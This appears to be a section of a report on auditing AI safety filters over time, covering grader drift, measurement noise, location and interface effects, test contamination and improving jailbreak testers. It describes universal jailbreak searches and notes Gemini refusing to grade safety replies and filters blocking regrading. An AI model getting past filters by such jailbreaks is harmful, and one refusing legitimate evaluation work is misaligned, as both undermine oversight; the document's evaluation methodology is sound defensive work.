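Switching graders can change the measured failure rate even when the filter hasn't changed. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a testing platform, compared two OpenAI models as possible graders on the same 190 conversation turns. GPT-4o counted 12.1% of the turns as full compliance with a harmful request, and the newer GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%. The two agreed on 83.7% of the turns, but in all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o found it and GPT-5.2 did not. A company that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 would have reported a large improvement on identical answers.

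A newer grader isn't necessarily more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an audit by Yang and colleagues in which successive releases of a commercial model did not clearly improve accuracy. Among the size increases tested within one family of graders, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly improved it.

The grader can also change without the auditor's knowledge if it runs on another company's service. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) used a fixed version of its main grader and checked a fingerprint, a code that the service returned with every call. It warns that a fixed name alone can't rule out a silent change. Changing the grading instructions can also change the scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a silent change of policy by keeping the same model and telling it to choose the lower score when undecided between two.

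The remedy is to grade the stored answers from release again with the new grader. If they too now show 4.8%, the filter probably hasn't changed. Kaplan argues that a grader's mistakes cancel if it judges both versions in the same way. This is nearly right. With the same se and sp for both versions,

apparent change = true change × (se + sp − 1)

When two rounds use the same grader, its false reports cancel on average, but the measured change is slightly smaller than the real one. If the grader catches 95% of failures and correctly passes 97% of other items, a rise of one percentage point appears as 0.92 points. The random variation that false reports add is a larger problem. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with this grader takes about 7,800 new items per round, compared with 2,300 for a grader that makes no errors.

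Kaplan found that the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in a comparison, and concluded that adding questions helps more than improving the grader. This conclusion may not hold for filters, because Kaplan estimated the grader's share by having it score the same replies twice. That method detects inconsistent scores but misses errors the grader makes both times, which matter most when real failures are rare.

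Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct the apparent rate, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

m = (apparent rate + sp − 1)/(se + sp − 1)

For the second grader this gives (0.048 + 0.97 − 1)/0.92, or about 2%, which matches the true rate. But the auditor must estimate se and sp from human-labeled items. With 200 correctly handled items, the specificity is uncertain by about 2.4 points either way, which makes the corrected miss rate uncertain by about 2.5 points, more than the miss rate itself.

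When misses are rare, it takes less work to have people read every item that the grader counts as a miss. In a test of 2,300 items, 4.8% is about 111 items, of which about 68 would be false reports. Removing them leaves about 44 real misses, or 1.9%. This is slightly below the true 2% because the grader did not flag a few real misses.

The correction also assumes that the grader errs as often on the test items as it did on the labeled ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic graders with human labels on answers that attacks had drawn out of language models, and found the graders on average only slightly better than chance. That result overstates how often graders err on an ordinary test, because the researchers labeled only answers that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful, which left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But the graders' accuracy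 varied with the attack, the model and the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) likewise found graders better at recognizing violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

An update that changes how a model phrases its answers could also change the grader's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against correcting two models' results with the same labeled items without a justification, and warns that in a close comparison even a modest remaining bias can make the worse model appear better. An auditor should therefore label some answers from each version of the filter.

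### Variation between runs

Two runs of the same system can give different results, even with the same grader. Kaplan measures this with a null test, which compares a system with itself, so any difference must be noise. The study used two small open-weight models and versions of them that Kaplan had trained on bad advice. Each of the 40 configurations answered every question twice. On 180 questions about whether a model seeks more power or resources than it needs, two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as chance would predict, so the stated uncertainty was about right.

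A company can check a filter's measurement noise by sending it the same test set twice, preferably on different days. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference between runs excludes zero in far more than 5% of such comparisons, the calculation is missing a source of noise. One possible source is the server. Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which two runs on a single server would not have revealed. The auditor should therefore run the old and new versions side by side on the same machines.

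Single runs are especially unreliable for borderline requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated harmful prompts with different random seeds and at different temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). Answers flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single run misclassified 7.6% of the prompts.

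Even at temperature 0, rounding errors vary with the batch of requests processed together. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often this changes a refusal. In three small models, an automatic scorer flagged a change in 0.51% of the safety tests. Kadadekar then read 63 of the candidate changes and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as compliance. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, though only one person checked the responses.

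In a larger test on 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. There were 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance, so batching did not make these models less safe overall.

Software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch can remove this noise. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspected changes, 22 reappeared with the standard software and none with the batch-independent version. But if the live service uses the standard software, a test with the batch-independent version will leave out failures that users encounter. Kadadekar recommends testing with the settings of the live service. An auditor could also use the batch-independent software to find out whether an update or the batching caused a particular miss.

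These studies concern chatbots' refusals. A classifier that returns a score doesn't pick words at random, so it should vary less. Rounding can still push a request across the threshold, but only if its score is already very close to it.

### Place, language and interface

Results can also depend on where and how the tester connects. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tested 15 models in 13 languages using 1,118 sensitive statements and questions. The team reached the online models through connections in 12 countries and collected over 700,000 replies. They counted a reply as moderated if the model refused or softened its answer, for example by changing the subject or adding long warnings.

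The moderated share was 22% for Portuguese, 28% for German and 34% for Zulu. Even for a single model, the share varied with the location of the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated about 29% of replies on German politics when the request came from Brazil, 35% from Germany and over 50% from India. An auditor who tested from Brazil in one round and from India in the next could mistake the effect of location for a large change in the service.

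Comparisons between whole countries are weaker evidence. Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but OpenAI's and Google's models were not available there. Of all the models, GPT-4.1 moderated the least and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was available in Russia, moderated the most, so the mix of models could explain some of the difference. The researchers also didn't repeat queries to measure the variation between runs. A higher moderation rate doesn't imply a lower miss rate, because many of the queries were ordinary political questions.

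Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, a follow-up for the FOCI workshop on internet freedom, compared chatbots' websites with their APIs. In one week of October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 both ways, from the same place in California. Graders then decided which of the two replies was more moderated, if either:

| Grader | Gemini: website stricter / API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter / API stricter |
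|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

The researchers conclude that the websites are consistently stricter, but this depends heavily on Claude Haiku's verdicts. If neither interface were stricter, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time, and the human verdicts are closer to even. A classifier the team had trained earlier found the opposite for Gemini, with 78% of website replies moderated and 89% of API replies. The study is good evidence that the choice of grader can affect the results more than the difference between website and API does.

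The team also tried to use Gemini as a grader, but it blocked every attempt for safety reasons. In *Who Drifted*, a content filter likewise kept four answers from being regraded. An auditor should count ungraded answers separately and have people judge them, since the most harmful answers may be the most likely to go ungraded.

A model's settings can hide drift. Kaplan trained one of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which 75% was harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, it gave acceptable answers to the power-seeking questions only 1.2 percentage points less often than after training on correct advice, a difference well within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. If a filter uses a reasoning model as a monitor, the auditor should test the monitor with the live service's reasoning limit, and again whenever that limit changes.

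To compare two versions of a filter, the auditor should keep the place, language, interface, type of account and settings the same. But a filter that is stable in English on the API may have become worse in Spanish on the website, and auditors can rarely test every combination. Twelve places, 13 languages and two interfaces make 312 combinations, and testing 2,300 items in each would mean more than 700,000 tests per version. The auditor can instead assign each item to a random combination and use the same one for both versions. This requires far fewer tests and can detect a widespread decline, but it may miss one confined to a single language.

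### Items that the filter has already seen

Once a company has trained a filter on the test items, the test no longer measures how the filter handles new requests. Suppose a filter misses 50 of 1,000 test items, and the company adds those 50 to the training data. The new version may catch all 1,000 even though its miss rate on similar new requests has fallen only from 5% to 4.5%.

Test items can end up in training data by accident. The training data for *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, turned out to contain the test items of PL-Guard, an otherwise ideal benchmark for evaluating it. The developers excluded PL-Guard and removed 149 of 1,000 items from a second benchmark and 461 of 24,000 from a third. Their search for copies ignored only differences in spacing and capitalization, so it would have missed reworded ones.

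It is harder to tell how much such overlap inflates scores. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one attack detector had an F1 of 1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and 0 on 200 unseen examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts. It suggests that training data may have included public benchmarks. In both cases, scores may instead have fallen because the new items were harder or of a different kind.

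A sealed reserve set avoids this ambiguity. Before release, the company writes twice as many items as it needs and splits them at random. Engineers can use the open half freely, while someone outside the team keeps the other half sealed. Because the split is random, a filter developed without either half should miss about the same share of each. If it later misses 1% of the open half and 4% of the sealed half, the difference comes from reuse, not harder items. The company must keep related items together when it splits them, or the sealed half will contain rewordings of open ones. Ming and colleagues took a similar precaution at Sangfor by setting aside the examples for retraining before they drew each test set.

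Reusing a test can also create the appearance of drift, even if the filter was never trained on the test items. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a filter on the same 1,000 items and releases the one with the lowest miss rate. If every version really misses 5% and their errors are independent, the best measured rate will be about 3.7% by luck. When a test on fresh items a year later gives 5%, the filter seems to have become worse. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real versions share many of their errors. Measuring the chosen version once on the sealed set before release gives a fair starting figure.

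Each use of the reserve weakens it, because an outside auditor who sends sealed items to a live service reveals them to the company, which may store them and later train on them. The auditor can reduce this risk by using only part of the reserve in each round and treating that part as public afterward.

The opposite problem is that a fixed test set becomes outdated. After a few years, every version of the filter may catch nearly all the items, while attackers have moved on to other methods. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that much shorter versions of safety benchmarks can reproduce the full results, which makes frequent checks practical, but warns that the same items may not remain informative for future models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends combining stable items with hidden ones that testers keep replacing. It also points out that outsiders can't check the hidden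 items. A company could let them do so later by publishing each batch after retiring it.

### Testers get better

A filter may also seem to decline because the testing has become more thorough. Suppose each attempt to get past it has a 0.1% chance of success. A team has about a 10% chance of finding a failure in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 3,000. If the company makes 100 attempts at release and 3,000 a year later, it will probably record a pass and then a failure, even if the filter hasn't changed.

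The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. It has found such jailbreaks in every system it tested. For biological misuse, the time rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. It went from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This comparison covers only two systems, and it understates the improvement in safeguards if the testers also became more skilled in those six months.

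Testing methods can also improve suddenly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A filter that withstood human experts in January could fail a test in March without having changed. Larger computing budgets have a similar effect. In a study of cyberattack tasks, AISI and the company Irregular found that AI agents succeeded more often when allowed more computing. The study measured what models can do, not how well filters resist attacks, but an automated search for a filter's failures should benefit from more computing too.

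More attempts also produce more false successes. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and a tester tries 100 variations of one request, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such errors accounted for a large part of the apparent success of an attack that tries many variations. Someone should therefore read every reported success before counting it as a filter failure.

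The company can separate improvement in the testers from decline in the filter by having today's testers attack the archived release version as well as the current one. Suppose testers needed eight hours to get past the release version when it was new, and today's testers need two hours to get past the current version. If today's testers also need two hours for the release version, the filter has not become easier to break. If they need six hours for the release version, better testing explains the fall from eight hours to six, and changes to the filter explain the fall from six to two.

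The time needed to break a filter varies a lot between people, so the measurement needs several testers. Anyone who has broken one version will also know what to try on the other, so half of the testers should start with each version, without knowing which is which.

If the company has no archived version, it can repeat the release test on the current filter, with the same methods and number of attempts. A method that failed throughout the original test but now works repeatedly is evidence that the filter has become worse. The company can do this only if it recorded what the first testers tried, including failed attempts.
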